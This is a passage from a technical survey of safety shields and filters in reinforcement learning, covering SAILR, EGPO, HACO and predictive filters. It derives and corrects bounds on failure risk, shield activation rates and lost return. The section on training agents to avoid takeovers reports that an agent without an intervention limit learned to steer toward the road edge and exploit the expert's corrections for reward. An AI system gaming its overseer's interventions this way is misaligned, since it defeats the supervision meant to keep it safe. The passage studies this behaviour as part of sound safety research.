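Since w is at most 1, this proves the theorem without the cap. The cap is 2 because the understatement and the relative risk are each at most 1 when all of the critic's values lie between 0 and 1. It has no practical effect, because C^π′ cannot exceed 1 when failure ends the run.

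The proof also contains a sharper bound. If the agent fails at step t, it spends all its time from step t+1 onwards in the failed state, which is a discounted share of γ^(t+1). Averaging over runs gives w = 1 − γC^π′. Substituting this and solving for C^π′ yields

C^π′ ≤ [q(d_0,μ) + H(σ + η)] / [1 + γH(σ + η)].

Wagener and colleagues derive an equivalent formula and then simplify it. Just before this point, one line of their proof mistakenly has the share of time after failure instead of the share before it, but the next line uses the correct share.

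### A worked case

Suppose H = 100, σ + η = 0.001 and the critic's initial estimate is zero. The theorem limits the violation value to 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, which is a 10% chance of failure in a run that lasts 100 steps on average. The sharper formula gives a bound of 0.1/1.099 = 0.091.

This second figure cannot be improved in general. Suppose the backup policy is perfectly safe and the critic is exact, so σ = 0, and the agent always chooses an action with a failure probability of 0.001. With η = 0.001, the shield permits every proposal, and the agent's violation value is 0.001/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 0.091.

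The bound can also be far above the true value. In the running example, with an exact critic and η = 0.005, the shield blocks every proposal to go fast, because going fast has a relative risk of 0.01. The agent never fails, yet the bound is 0.05. The bound is loose here because it also covers cases where actions have a relative risk just below the threshold, and this example has no such actions.

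A designer can also use the theorem to calculate how small σ + η must be to meet a target violation value. To keep that value below 0.01, σ + η must be at most 0.0001 when H = 100 and at most 0.00001 when H = 1,000. Long missions therefore need critics that are very accurate at each step.

### Why safety from the start is enough

The theorem's bound includes the backup policy's estimated risk only at the starting states. The bound holds even if the agent later reaches states where the backup policy is almost certain to fail.

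The reason is easy to see when the critic is exact and η = 0. If an action would take the agent to a place where the backup policy no longer works, it is riskier than letting the backup policy act now, so the shield blocks it. The agent can still end up in a bad state by chance, but the initial risk estimate already accounts for this.

Under these conditions, the average of γ^t q(s_t,μ) never increases as the shielded agent moves through the environment. If it starts at 0.001 and γ = 0.99, then after ten steps the probability that the agent is in a state where the backup policy has a violation value of 0.5 or more is at most 0.001/(0.5 × 0.99^10), or about 0.0022.

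The backup policy therefore does not have to work from every state. Emergency braking can serve as a car's backup even if it fails at high speed on ice, as long as it works from the car's starting state and the critic identifies actions that would make braking ineffective.

### Blocking what an expert would rarely do

A shield can also work without a critic if it has access to a competent expert. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, call their method EGPO. An expert policy μ oversees a learning driver and takes over when the driver proposes an action that the expert itself would be unlikely to choose. The shield permits action a only if μ(a|s) ≥ ρ, where ρ is the confidence level. (Peng and colleagues write η for this level, but it has a different meaning from the threshold in SAILR.)

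Their safety assumption is that in every state, the expert's next action causes a failure with probability at most ε. Let K′ be the size of the largest set of permitted actions in any state. This is a count for separate actions and a length, area or volume for continuous ones. The bound is

C^π′ ≤ Hε (1 + 1/ρ + γHK′).

The proof, in the appendix of the paper, applies the performance difference lemma with the expert as the reference policy, so C^π′ is C^μ plus H times the average risk advantage of the executed actions. The expert's own violation value C^μ is at most Hε. When the shield blocks a proposal, the expert acts, and the advantages of its choices average to zero. Only the permitted proposals remain. If s′ is the state that follows, each of them has a risk advantage of

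c(s,a) + γC^μ(s′) − C^μ(s).

The proof bounds the three terms separately:

- Immediate failure, c(s,a), contributes at most ε/ρ. The expert takes every permitted action with probability at least ρ. If the failure probabilities of these actions added up to more than ε/ρ, the expert alone would fail more often than ε.
- Future failure, γC^μ(s′), contributes at most γHεK′, because the expert's violation value is at most Hε in any state and K′ limits the size of the permitted set.
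- The last term, −C^μ(s), is never positive, so the proof drops it.

Multiplying the sum by H and adding C^μ gives the formula in the main text, so the theorem and the appendix agree.

### The cost of the squared horizon

If the expert error ε is 0.001, γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.1 and K′ = 1, the expert alone has at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 expected discounted failures. The bound for the shielded agent is 11, which is the sum of 0.1 from the expert's own violation value, 1 from immediate failures and 9.9 from the H² term.

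The squared term is an artefact of the proof. Each step changes the expert's future risk from C^μ(s) to γC^μ(s′), and along a run these changes largely cancel, as in the telescoping sum behind the lemma. The proof instead adds the maximum future risk at every step without subtracting the risk that was present before the step.

Adding up the risk of each step directly avoids the problem. Permitted proposals cause failure with probability at most ε/ρ per step, and the expert's replacement actions add at most ε. Therefore

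C^π′ ≤ Hε (1 + 1/ρ),

which is 1.1 in the example, a tenth of the published bound. This argument does not need the performance difference lemma, because the assumption already limits the expert's error in every state.

The factor 1/ρ reflects a real weakness. Suppose an expert goes fast on 10% of steps and going fast causes failure with probability 0.01, so the expert's risk is 0.001 per step. With ρ = 0.1, the shield lets the agent go fast on every step, which raises the risk to 0.01 per step, ten times the expert's. A rule based only on how often the expert takes an action can't identify actions that are acceptable occasionally but dangerous when repeated regularly.

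Peng and colleagues found that performance declined as they raised the confidence level ρ above 0.05. At that level, 1/ρ is 20, so a designer who lowers ρ to give the agent more freedom accepts a much weaker guarantee. The agent also had more collisions in training when the expert's success rate was 60% or 30% instead of 86%. This fits the role of ε in the bound but does not test the formula.

### A gap for continuous actions

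The bound on immediate failures uses the inequality π(a|s) ≤ 1, which always holds for discrete actions because π(a|s) is then a probability. For continuous actions, π(a|s) is a probability density, which can be much larger than 1 if the policy concentrates on a narrow range of actions.

The theorem can then fail. Suppose actions are numbers between 0 and 1, an expert chooses among them uniformly, and every action below 0.001 causes a collision, after which driving continues. The expert's density is 1 everywhere, so a shield with ρ = 0.1 permits every action. As in the earlier calculation, ε = 0.001 and K′ = 1, so the bound is again 11. An agent that always picks an action below 0.001 collides on every step, so its violation value is 100.

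Limiting the agent's density to at most M, where M ≥ 1, corrects the direct bound, which becomes Hε(1 + M/ρ). This correction matters for the intended use because the driving agents of Peng and colleagues choose continuous steering and acceleration.

With separate actions and deterministic outcomes, the guarantee is much better than the published formula implies. The expert takes a fatal action with probability at most ε, so any confidence level above ε blocks it. Only the expert's own errors remain, so the violation value is at most Hε, which is 0.1 in the example.

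### Supervisors who miss dangers

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) replaces the expert policy with a person at a steering wheel who decides when to take over. Its method, HACO, allows for two kinds of human error. In any state, the person's own action causes a failure with probability at most ε, and the set of unsafe actions that the person would let through has size at most κ.

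The proof is the same as for EGPO, with κ in place of ε/ρ. The printed theorem reads

C^π′ ≤ H(ε + κ + γHε²K′),

but the line before it in the proof has ε where the theorem has ε². With ε = κ = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and K′ = 1, the printed bound is 0.21, while the proof supports only 10.1. Adding up the risk of each step directly rescues the printed result. It gives C^π′ ≤ H(ε + κ), or 0.2, which is lower than both.

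The definition of κ has the same gap for continuous actions, because it measures how many dangerous actions the supervisor misses, not how often the agent proposes them. An agent that always proposes the one dangerous manoeuvre its supervisor misses will fail constantly, even if κ is tiny. One can close the gap by defining κ as the per-step probability that the agent proposes a dangerous action, the supervisor lets it through and a failure follows. The bound H(ε + κ) then holds for any kind of action, but κ changes with the agent's policy.

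This definition also covers shields that fail only occasionally. The imperfect shield in the running example misses 10% of fast proposals at random. The agent proposes fast half the time, so κ = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The backup policy never fails, so ε = 0 and the bound is 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005, almost exactly the true violation value.

In Li and colleagues' experiments with HACO, the human acted on 8,316 of 30,000 training steps, and about 30 violations occurred. A standard learning algorithm with a collision penalty but no supervisor had about 2,768 violations over a million training steps. The rates are 1.0 and 2.8 violations per thousand steps, so much of the hundredfold difference in the totals comes from HACO's shorter training.

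### Which assumptions one can check

| The shield blocks | Bound on C^π′ | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Any action that could leave Ω | 0 | The agent starts in Ω, and the model includes every possible outcome |
| Actions riskier than the backup policy by more than η | q(d_0,μ) + H(σ + η) | The critic is σ-admissible in every state, and failure ends the run |
| Actions that the expert takes with probability below ρ | Hε(1 + 1/ρ) | The expert's error is at most ε in every state, and π(a 	given s) is at most 1 |
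| Actions that a supervisor rejects | H(ε + κ) | The supervisor's action error and missed danger are at most ε and κ in every state |

For a perfect shield, one can check the starting state directly once Ω is available. While it runs, a shield can watch for transitions that its model rules out. A single such transition shows that the model is incomplete, but no amount of data can prove that the model includes every possible outcome.

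The easiest part of SAILR's rule to test is the backup policy's safety from the start. If 3,000 independent runs of the backup policy end without failure, its failure probability per run is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. Admissibility is harder to establish. A computer can test the inequality for every state and action when the model is known and the number of states is modest, but tests can cover only a sample of them when the critic is learned and the states are continuous.

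By the performance difference lemma, the critic's average one-step error in shielded runs equals (C^π′ − q(d_0,μ))/H. Measuring this error from records of those runs is therefore equivalent to measuring the agent's violation value, and the result applies only to the policy that produced the records. Admissibility in every state extends the guarantee to policies that nobody has run yet.

The expert-based bounds need a stronger backup policy than SAILR does. The expert's error must be small in every state, including those that only a reckless learner would reach. If a crash is unavoidable in even one state, ε is 1 and the bound is useless. Ordinary test drives measure the expert's average error in the states it visits, which gives only a lower bound on ε. The expert of Peng and colleagues averaged 1.26 collisions per test episode, with a listed limit of 1,500 steps per episode, so its ε was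 at least about 0.0008.

Missed dangers are hard to measure for a different reason. Accidents after permitted actions show how often the supervisor fails to block the current agent's dangerous actions, but they give no information about dangerous actions the agent has not yet tried.

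## How often the shield activates

A shield that replaced every action the agent proposes would satisfy all the violation bounds above, but the agent's policy would then contribute nothing. Choosing a shield therefore also requires a limit on how often it activates.

### Live and shadow activation

The live activation rate describes the shield in operation. Records of the unshielded agent yield a different number. While π runs without interference, the shield can still evaluate each proposal and log the steps on which it would have acted. The discounted share of these steps is the shadow activation rate:

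shadow activation rate = Σ_s d^π(s) b(s)

The live rate averages the same b(s), weighted by the occupancy of π′. In the running example with the imperfect shield, the shadow rate is 0.9569 × 0.45 = 0.431, which is close to the live rate of 0.448 because failure is rare.

In other environments, the two rates can differ by a factor of H. Suppose the agent stands at a one-way exit, the shield blocks leaving, and π always proposes to leave. Without the shield, the agent leaves on the first step and never returns. The log contains one activation, at step 0, so the shadow rate is 1−γ, or 0.1 when γ = 0.9. With the shield, the backup policy keeps the agent at the exit and π proposes to leave on every step, so the live rate is 1.

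The live rate can also be lower than the shadow rate. Suppose π is about to enter a region where the shield would block every action π proposes, but a single replacement sends the agent to a harmless region that it never leaves. The live rate is then 0.1 and the shadow rate is 1.

### The first activation

Let τ be the step at which the shield first acts. The first-activation weight F is the average of γ^τ over runs, counting runs in which the shield never acts as zero. The shield changes nothing before it first acts, so shielded and unshielded runs have the same distribution up to and including the first blocked proposal, and therefore the same F.

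This makes F a link between the two rates. In a shielded run, every activation happens at step τ or later, so the discounted share of steps with an activation is at most

(1−γ)(γ^τ + γ^(τ+1) + …) = γ^τ.

Averaging over runs shows that the live rate is at most F. In an unshielded run, the first blocked proposal adds γ^τ to the discounted count of blocked proposals, and later ones can only increase the count. The average count is H times the shadow rate, so F is at most that. Together,

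live rate ≤ F ≤ H × shadow rate.

Exchanging the two kinds of run in the same argument gives shadow rate ≤ F ≤ H × live rate. The one-way exit attains both limits in the first chain, so neither limit can be tightened without further assumptions.

| Case, with γ = 0.9 | Shadow rate | Live rate | F | H × shadow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, perfect shield | 0.478 | 0.5 | 0.909 | 4.78 |
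| Running example, imperfect shield | 0.431 | 0.448 | 0.890 | 4.31 |
| Policy that keeps proposing a blocked exit | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy that needs a single correction | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Like the violation value, F is the probability that an event, here the shield's first activation, happens before a random stopping time. Wagener and colleagues use the same quantity, apart from a factor of γ that arises because they number the steps differently, and describe it as the probability that a policy visits the blocked set.

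Shielded runs are enough to estimate F, because F depends only on when the shield first activates. Measuring the shadow rate requires either a simulator or unshielded runs, which may be dangerous.

### Chattering

Control engineers call a common form of repeated override "chattering". Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, describe it as an oscillation between a controller's commands and a safety filter's corrections. The controller steers towards a limit, the filter pushes the system back, and the controller approaches the limit again. Oh and colleagues note that earlier control studies reported chattering in policies that do not take their filter into account.

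The policy at the one-way exit is an extreme case. It chooses actions from the current state alone, and a blocked proposal leaves the state unchanged, so the policy proposes the same action again and the shield activates again. This is hard to predict from logs of unshielded runs, because an unshielded controller may cross the limit only once.

Chattering can also weaken the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that a filter relies on a model with a known maximum error. If engineers measured that error under smooth commands, it may be larger when the commands change rapidly.

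A standard predictive filter makes the smallest change to the next command that keeps a safe continuation available. The multi-step version simulates the controller for the next M steps and minimises a weighted sum of the corrections over all of them. It needs a controller that it can query in simulation, so it cannot be used with a human operator unless there is another way to predict the operator's commands.

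They tested both filters on a small quadrotor. Its controller tried to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to each side, while the filter had to keep the quadrotor within 0.75 metres. Looking ten steps ahead reduced the average oscillation near the limits (chattering) from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres and the overall magnitude of the corrections by 31%. However, the average number of steps with a correction of more than 10% rose from 76 to 194 out of 497. The filter made smaller corrections but started earlier. Less chattering therefore does not imply a lower activation rate, which counts corrections regardless of size.

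### A bound from excess risk

The performance difference lemma can limit activation without a count of past activations. The reference policy this time is the least-risk policy, which has the lowest possible violation value from every state. Let C^min be its average violation value over the starting states, and A_C^min(s,a) the risk advantage of an action relative to it. Since no policy is safer, no action can have a negative risk advantage. The lemma gives

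C^π − C^min = H Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) A_C^min(s,a).

The left-hand side is the excess risk of π. Suppose that every action the shield blocks has a risk advantage of at least g. Blocked proposals make up a share of the unshielded agent's time equal to the shadow rate, so they contribute at least Hg times that rate to the sum. The other terms are zero or positive. Therefore

shadow rate ≤ (C^π − C^min) / (Hg).

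A policy that is nearly as safe as possible can only rarely propose actions that are much riskier than necessary. Multiplying by H gives F ≤ (C^π − C^min)/g, and the live rate has the same limit.

In the running example, C^min = 0 and the fast action has a risk advantage of 0.01, so the bound for the perfect shield is 0.04785/(10 × 0.01) = 0.4785. This equals the shadow rate because all the excess risk comes from blocked proposals, and each adds exactly g. The corresponding bound on F is 4.785, which is useless because F cannot exceed 1.

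The argument fails if the backup policy μ is not the safest available. Suppose π takes slightly more risk than μ on half of its steps and less risk, by the same amount, on the other half. The advantages relative to μ cancel, so the two policies have equal violation values, but a shield might still block half of π's proposals.

The least-risk policy also has an advantage as the backup policy itself. Wagener and colleagues consider the rules in their framework with a threshold of zero, a critic with σ = 0 and an initial risk estimate equal to C^min. They prove that the rule with the exact values of the least-risk policy lets the agent explore at least as many state-action pairs before the first intervention as any other rule in this class. A lemma in their proof also implies that, in every state the agent can reach before an intervention, this rule blocks only actions that the others would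 block too. Its first activation therefore never comes earlier than theirs, and its F is the lowest in the class.

### What one threshold cannot do

Suppose that a shield uses the relative-risk rule with threshold η, the least-risk policy as its backup and an exact critic. All that is certain about a blocked action is that its risk advantage is more than η, so g = η and the activation bound is

shadow rate ≤ (C^π − C^min) / (Hη).

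The violation bound for the same shield is C^π′ ≤ C^min + Hη. This bound is lower than the unshielded policy's own violation value only if Hη is smaller than the excess risk C^π − C^min, but the activation bound is then greater than 1 and gives no information.

For example, suppose H = 100 and π has an excess risk of 0.02. With η = 0.0001, the shielded agent's violation value is at most 0.01 above the minimum, half the excess of π, but the activation bound is 2. Raising η to 0.0004 lowers the activation bound to 0.5 but raises the bound on the shielded agent's excess risk to 0.04, twice the excess of π.

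The sharper violation bound from the previous section does not help, because it improves on π exactly when the activation bound is above 1 − γC^π. That value is the share of time the unshielded agent spends in states before failure, and the shadow rate can never exceed it anyway.

Tighter algebra would not remove this difficulty. If every action π proposes has a risk advantage just above η, the shield blocks all of them. Yet this policy can have the same total excess risk as one that takes a large risk once in a thousand steps and is otherwise as safe as possible.

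### A gap between allowed and blocked risk

Both bounds are useful at once if few actions have intermediate risk. Suppose every allowed action has a risk advantage of at most η and every blocked action at least g, where g is much larger than η. The violation bound then depends on η and the activation bound on g.

Let H = 100, η = 0.00001 and g = 0.05, with an excess risk of 0.02 as before. The three limits are:

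- The shielded agent's violation value is at most 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001 above the minimum.
- The shadow rate is at most 0.02/(100 × 0.05) = 0.004.
- F is at most 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, and so is the live rate.

The shield therefore removes at least 95% of the excess risk, and it would have acted on at most 0.4% of the unshielded agent's discounted time. The limit on live activation is a hundred times higher, at 40%, and an example with one-way exits shows that it cannot be lower in general. Suppose that 40% of runs start at an exit, and that leaving through it causes failure with probability 0.05 and otherwise leads to permanent safety. In these runs π always proposes to leave, and in the others it takes no risk. The excess risk is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and the shadow rate is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. If the backup policy keeps the agent at the exit, F and the live rate are both 0.4.

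Whether a gap exists depends on the environment and the agent's policy. The running example has one because the agent has only two actions. Where risk rises smoothly with speed or steering angle, an agent may choose actions of any intermediate risk. If π chooses such actions on a discounted share m of its steps and the shield blocks them too, the shadow bound increases by m and the bound on F increases by Hm. With H = 100 and m = 0.1%, the bound on F increases by 0.1.

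A wide gap also makes the shield less sensitive to errors in its critic. If the threshold lies halfway between η and g, the shield classifies every action correctly as long as the critic's estimates of relative risk are off by less than half the gap. In the example, this allows errors of almost 0.025.

### Training the agent to avoid takeovers

These bounds treat π as fixed, but training can teach an agent to trigger its shield less often. One option is to end the training episode at the first intervention. EGPO, the expert-guided method of Peng and colleagues, instead lets the episode continue and limits the number of interventions.

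Let k_t be 1 if the expert takes over at step t and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises its return subject to

E[ Σ_t γ^t k_t ] ≤ K.

The left-hand side is H times the live activation rate. Peng and colleagues set K = 20 and γ = 0.99, so the constraint as written permits a live rate of up to 0.2. To enforce it, they use a second critic to estimate future takeovers and subtract a penalty of λ per takeover from the agent's objective. They raise λ when there are too many takeovers and lower it when there are few.

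The rule for updating λ compares K with the undiscounted number of takeovers per episode, which is a stricter test than using the discounted number. In an episode of 1,500 steps, 20 takeovers are only 1.3% of the steps.

Adjusting λ in proportion to the accumulated excess alone made training unstable. Peng and colleagues therefore used a PID controller, which also responds to the current excess and its rate of change. Removing the controller lowered the trained agent's success rate from 85% to 67% in test drives without the expert.

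Removing the limit altogether had a much larger effect. The expert took over extremely often, and the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. Its success rate without the expert was zero, because the expert's interventions during training had kept the car moving and the agent earned reward without having to drive well.

The agent can also learn from the takeovers alone. When Peng and colleagues set the driving reward to zero, leaving takeovers as the only training signal, the agent still succeeded in 79% of test drives. The limit on takeovers works only if the agent can meet it. At a confidence level of 1, the expert acts on every step whatever the agent proposes, and λ grows large enough to damage training.

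### Replacing actions before an emergency

Robots often have a failsafe controller that stops them when a collision is possible. The stops prevent harm, but they can be abrupt and take time to recover from. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the number of stops by checking each action earlier.

In their system, each action of the agent lasts for several control steps. The failsafe shield looks only one control step ahead and checks that a safe stop is still possible after it. It may therefore allow an action to begin and then interrupt it halfway. The added check covers the whole action followed by a stop, using every position that the robot and the obstacles could reach in that time. If a collision is possible, the system changes the action before it starts, in one of two ways:

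- Proactive replacement draws random actions until one passes the check. If none passes after a set number of attempts, the robot executes a neutral action, such as not moving.
- Proactive projection looks for a safe target near the intended one. It follows the straight line from the robot's position to the intended end point and keeps the longest stretch that is free of collisions. If the robot already stands too close to an obstacle, the target is the nearest point outside the danger zone.

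The failsafe shield stays in place, so safety does not depend on either method finding a good action.

In a simulated task where a robot arm worked near a person, the failsafe controller intervened on 2.5% of the agent's steps. Replacement and projection each reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly. In a set of navigation tasks, projection again greatly reduced the interventions, but replacement was less effective because often none of the randomly drawn actions passed the check.

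Thumm and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of penalizing interventions. In one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention made no difference, while a penalty of 0.1 led the agent to prioritize avoiding the shield over the task and perform much worse. An adjustable penalty like the one in EGPO worked better in the navigation tasks. In the robot-arm task, even extensive tuning of this penalty did not produce a policy that both performed well and needed few interventions.

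The tenfold reduction applies only to failsafe interventions. Proactive replacement and projection also override the agent, so they count towards the live activation rate as defined here. A system can therefore have fewer failsafe interventions and still override more of the agent's actions in total.

### Learning the cost of future corrections

A filter that makes the smallest possible correction now may need much larger ones later. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to estimate the total size of future corrections. They measure the size of a correction as the squared distance between the controller's command and the executed one. The network's output W(x) estimates the smallest total, from state x onwards, that keeps the system safe.

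At each step, the filter considers only commands that satisfy a fixed safety condition. Among these, it prefers commands close to the controller's own for which

W(next state) − W(current state) + cost of the correction ≤ ζ + δ.

Here ζ is a fixed tolerance and δ ≥ 0 is a slack variable that lets the filter exceed the tolerance at a penalty. The left-hand side resembles the one-step error in the general form of the performance difference lemma, with correction costs in place of rewards and no discounting. The safety condition does not involve W, so a poor estimate can raise correction costs but cannot make the system unsafe.

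Adding up the inequality over N steps makes the W terms telescope. Suppose that W is within e of the true minimum cost along the way, and that N steps are enough to include all the corrections an optimal filter would need. Then

total cost ≤ lowest possible cost + 2e + Nζ + Σ_k δ_k.

The estimation error e appears only at the start and end of the run, so its term does not grow with N, although the other two terms can. The filter determines the slack as it runs, and a worse estimate W may require more slack or a larger tolerance. Autenrieb and colleagues state that the bound therefore does not guarantee an improvement over a conventional filter.

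In tests with ζ = 0, a simulated quadrotor had to fly past two spherical obstacles. Across 100 starting states not used in training, the method reduced the average total cost by 49.5%, from 200.5 with a conventional filter to 101.3. The cost was lower from every start, and two other networks trained with different random initialisations gave reductions of 50.6% and 49.2%. A filter that optimised 15 steps ahead reached 83.8 but needed about 25 milliseconds per step instead of 3.3. All the tests used the same obstacles as the training, so they do not show how well the network would work in a new environment.

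In one run, the controller's initial command satisfied the safety condition, and the conventional filter left it unchanged. The new filter altered it at a cost of 0.72 to avoid larger corrections near the obstacles. The total cost of the run was 93.6 with the new filter, compared with 218.0 with the conventional one.

That first correction was an extra activation. The method minimises total effort, which is the sum of the squared sizes of the corrections, so one correction of size 10 counts as much as a hundred of size 1. Total effort can therefore halve even if the shield activates more often.

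## Return lost relative to the unshielded policy

The value loss L = V^π − V^π′ depends on both how often the shield activates and how much value the agent gives up each time. A single replacement that switches a machine off can forfeit most of the return, while replacing actions with equally valuable ones loses none, however often it happens.

### An exact formula for the loss

In each state, the shield takes probability π(a|s)β(s,a) away from every action a and gives the total, b(s), to the backup policy μ. The average advantage of the shielded policy's choices, relative to π, is therefore

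Σ_a π′(a|s) A^π(s,a) = Σ_a π(a|s) A^π(s,a) − Σ_a π(a|s) β(s,a) A^π(s,a) + b(s) Σ_a μ(a|s) A^π(s,a).

The first term on the right is zero, because the advantages of π's own choices average to zero. In the other two terms, replace each advantage by Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). The V^π(s) parts cancel, since the blocked probabilities add up to b(s). Write Q^π(s,μ) for the average of Q^π(s,a) over the backup policy's choices. The performance difference lemma then gives

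L = H Σ_s d^π′(s) Σ_a π(a|s) β(s,a) [Q^π(s,a) − Q^π(s,μ)].

The term in square brackets is the value gap of an activation, which is the difference between the return after the blocked action and the return after the replacement if π acts unshielded from then on. Later activations have their own terms in the sum. The loss is therefore H times the live activation rate times the average value gap per activation.

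In the running example, going fast earns 0.4 more than going slow but has a 1% chance of losing the discounted value of the working state, so the value gap is 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.01 × 7.656 = 0.3311. With the imperfect shield, the live activation rate is 0.448, so L = 10 × 0.448 × 0.3311 = 1.483, as before.

Exchanging the roles of π and π′ in the lemma gives a second exact formula:

L = H Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) β(s,a) [Q^π′(s,a) − Q^π′(s,μ)]

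This one averages over the states that the unshielded agent visits, and its value gaps are calculated with the shield staying on afterwards. For the perfect shield in the running example, the value gap is the advantage of 0.346 calculated earlier.

### Choosing the replacement

The first formula suggests replacing a blocked action with the permitted action that has the highest value. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action, so the shield can easily look up the best permitted one.

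Ranking replacements by Q^π can still favour the worse one, because Q^π does not account for later activations. Suppose one replacement leads to a state where π would earn 10, but the shield also blocks the action that earns it, so the agent gets nothing. Another replacement leads to a certain return of 5. Q^π ranks the first replacement higher, while Q^π′ ranks the second higher. By the lemma, switching to replacements with a higher Q^π′ never lowers the shielded return, because every such switch has a non-negative advantage relative to π′. Autenrieb and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on correction costs. They build the safety conditions into the quantity their network learns, whereas they describe Alipour Shahraki and Lessard (2026) as using a task-value function without constraints.

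The choice of replacement can matter a great deal. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated a car that could park in any of four places. Its policy proposed a manoeuvre towards each place and gave each manoeuvre a weight. One filter corrected only the manoeuvre with the highest weight, and another looked for a safe path that was likely under all four taken together.

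When a wall blocked the favoured side and the filters planned 20 steps ahead, the car never reached a parking place in 50 runs with the first filter, and the average return was 213. In the run the paper illustrates, the car stopped near the wall. With the second filter, the car reached a parking place in all 50 runs, and the average return was 366. The car didn't collide with anything under either filter. Without the wall, the simpler filter did slightly better, with an average return of 382 against 360.

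Jun and Joa also give a return of 528 for the unfiltered policy, but they measured it in a car park without obstacles. The difference between 528 and 366 is not L, because part of it comes from the obstacles.

### Bounds from activation data

Action values are often unavailable, but records of activations are enough for a rough bound. Shielded and unshielded runs have the same distribution until the shield first acts, at step τ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the unshielded agent can earn at most γ^τ H from then on, and the shielded agent earns at least zero. Averaging over runs gives

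L ≤ HF,

where F is the first-activation weight. Wagener and colleagues prove the main part of this bound in a lemma about runs that end at the first intervention. Ending a run there costs at most HF if there is no further penalty, and a shielded agent that carries on can only earn more.

A bound in terms of the live activation rate follows from the exact formula. No value gap can exceed H, so

L ≤ H² × live activation rate.

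This bound is never tighter than the first, because F is at most H times the live rate. For the imperfect shield in the running example, the first bound is 8.90, which is six times the true loss. The second is 44.8, which gives no information because the maximum return is 10.

Neither bound can be improved without further assumptions, because both are exact for the earlier example of a machine that earns 1 per step until its shield switches it off by mistake, with probability 0.001 per step. At H = 100, F is 0.091, and the live activation rate is 0.00091 because the shield acts at most once in a run. The value gap is H because the replacement is irreversible. Both bounds give 9.1, which equals the loss.

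If the shield merely paused the machine for one step, the value gap would be 1 and the loss only 0.1. More generally, suppose that k steps after a replacement the agent would be, on average, in a state worth at least as much to π as if the shield had let the proposal through. The replacement can then cost at most the rewards of those k steps, so the value gap is at most k and

L ≤ kH × live activation rate.

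The running example satisfies this condition with k = 1. Going slow always leads back to the working state, so the next state is never worse than after going fast. The bound is 4.48, and it falls to 1.79 if we also know that the immediate rewards differ by only 0.4.

### When the shielded policy stays close to the original

Some filters are designed to change the agent's behaviour as little as possible. Jun and Joa bound the loss by how far the filter changes the action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

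KL(π′‖π) = Σ_a π′(a|s) log[π′(a|s)/π(a|s)]

Let D_KL be its largest value in any state, and let M be the largest advantage of any action relative to π, ignoring the sign. Their theorem says

L ≤ √2 γ H² M √D_KL.

In the running example, the imperfect shield changes the probabilities of fast and slow from 0.5 each to 0.05 and 0.95, so D_KL = 0.495. With M = 0.1656, the bound is 14.8.

One factor of H is unnecessary. Since π's own advantages average to zero, the average advantage of π′ in a state is Σ_a [π′(a|s) − π(a|s)] A^π(s,a). Its magnitude is at most M times the L1 distance between the two action distributions. Pinsker's inequality, which Jun and Joa also use, limits that distance to √(2 D_KL). The lemma then gives

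L ≤ √2 H M √D_KL,

or 1.65 in the example, close to the true 1.483. For discount factors below 1/2, the published bound is smaller than this one and can fail. As γ approaches zero, it predicts no loss at all, although a replacement can lose reward immediately.

| Information used, for the imperfect shield | Bound on L |
|---|---|
| Value gap of each activation | 1.483, exact |
| Largest advantage M and KL divergence | 1.65 |
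| Live rate, with a reward difference of 0.4 and no harm to the next state | 1.79 |
| Live rate, with no harm to the next state | 4.48 |
| First-activation weight F | 8.90 |
| Live rate alone | 44.8 |

Bounds of this kind are uninformative if the shield ever executes an action that π would never choose, because the KL divergence is then infinite. An emergency stop is often such an action. The filter of Jun and Joa has the same problem because it executes a single command in each state, and a single command has infinite KL divergence from a continuous distribution. A bound that uses the L1 distance directly avoids this problem.

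### Safer policies lose less

The loss also has a limit that depends on how unsafe π was. Suppose, as in the previous section, that every blocked action has a risk advantage of at least g relative to the least-risk policy. Then F is at most (C^π − C^min)/g, and so

L ≤ H (C^π − C^min)/g.

With H = 100, an excess risk of 0.02 and g = 0.05, the loss is at most 40 out of a possible return of 100. A policy with a tenth of the excess risk would lose at most 4.

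The second exact formula gives a sharper limit. Let Δ ≥ 0 be the largest value gap under the shielded policy, Q^π′(s,a) − Q^π′(s,μ), for any blocked action. The loss is at most HΔ times the shadow rate, and the shadow rate is at most (C^π − C^min)/(Hg). Therefore

L ≤ (Δ/g) (C^π − C^min).

The agent loses at most Δ/g in return per unit of excess risk. For the perfect shield in the running example, this ratio is 0.346/0.01 = 34.6. Multiplying it by the excess risk of 0.0478 gives 1.656, which is exactly the loss. The agent therefore loses 34.6 units of return for each expected discounted failure the shield prevents.

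These limits depend on the shield blocking only risky actions. The shield that switches off a harmless machine has g = 0, and its loss does not depend on the risk of π.

### When a shield raises the return

The value loss is negative if the replacements are worth more than the actions they replace. For the perfect shield in the running example, with failure probability p for going fast,

L = 0.8/(0.1 + 0.45p) − 6.

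The lost return is zero at p = 2/27, or about 0.074, the same break-even point as for the imperfect shield. At p = 0.2 it is −1.79, so the shield raises the return from 4.21 to 6.

The break-even point is the same because the value gap in the first exact formula, 0.4 − 0.9pV^π, depends on π and the environment but not on how reliably the shield detects fast proposals. A weaker shield has a smaller effect of the same sign.

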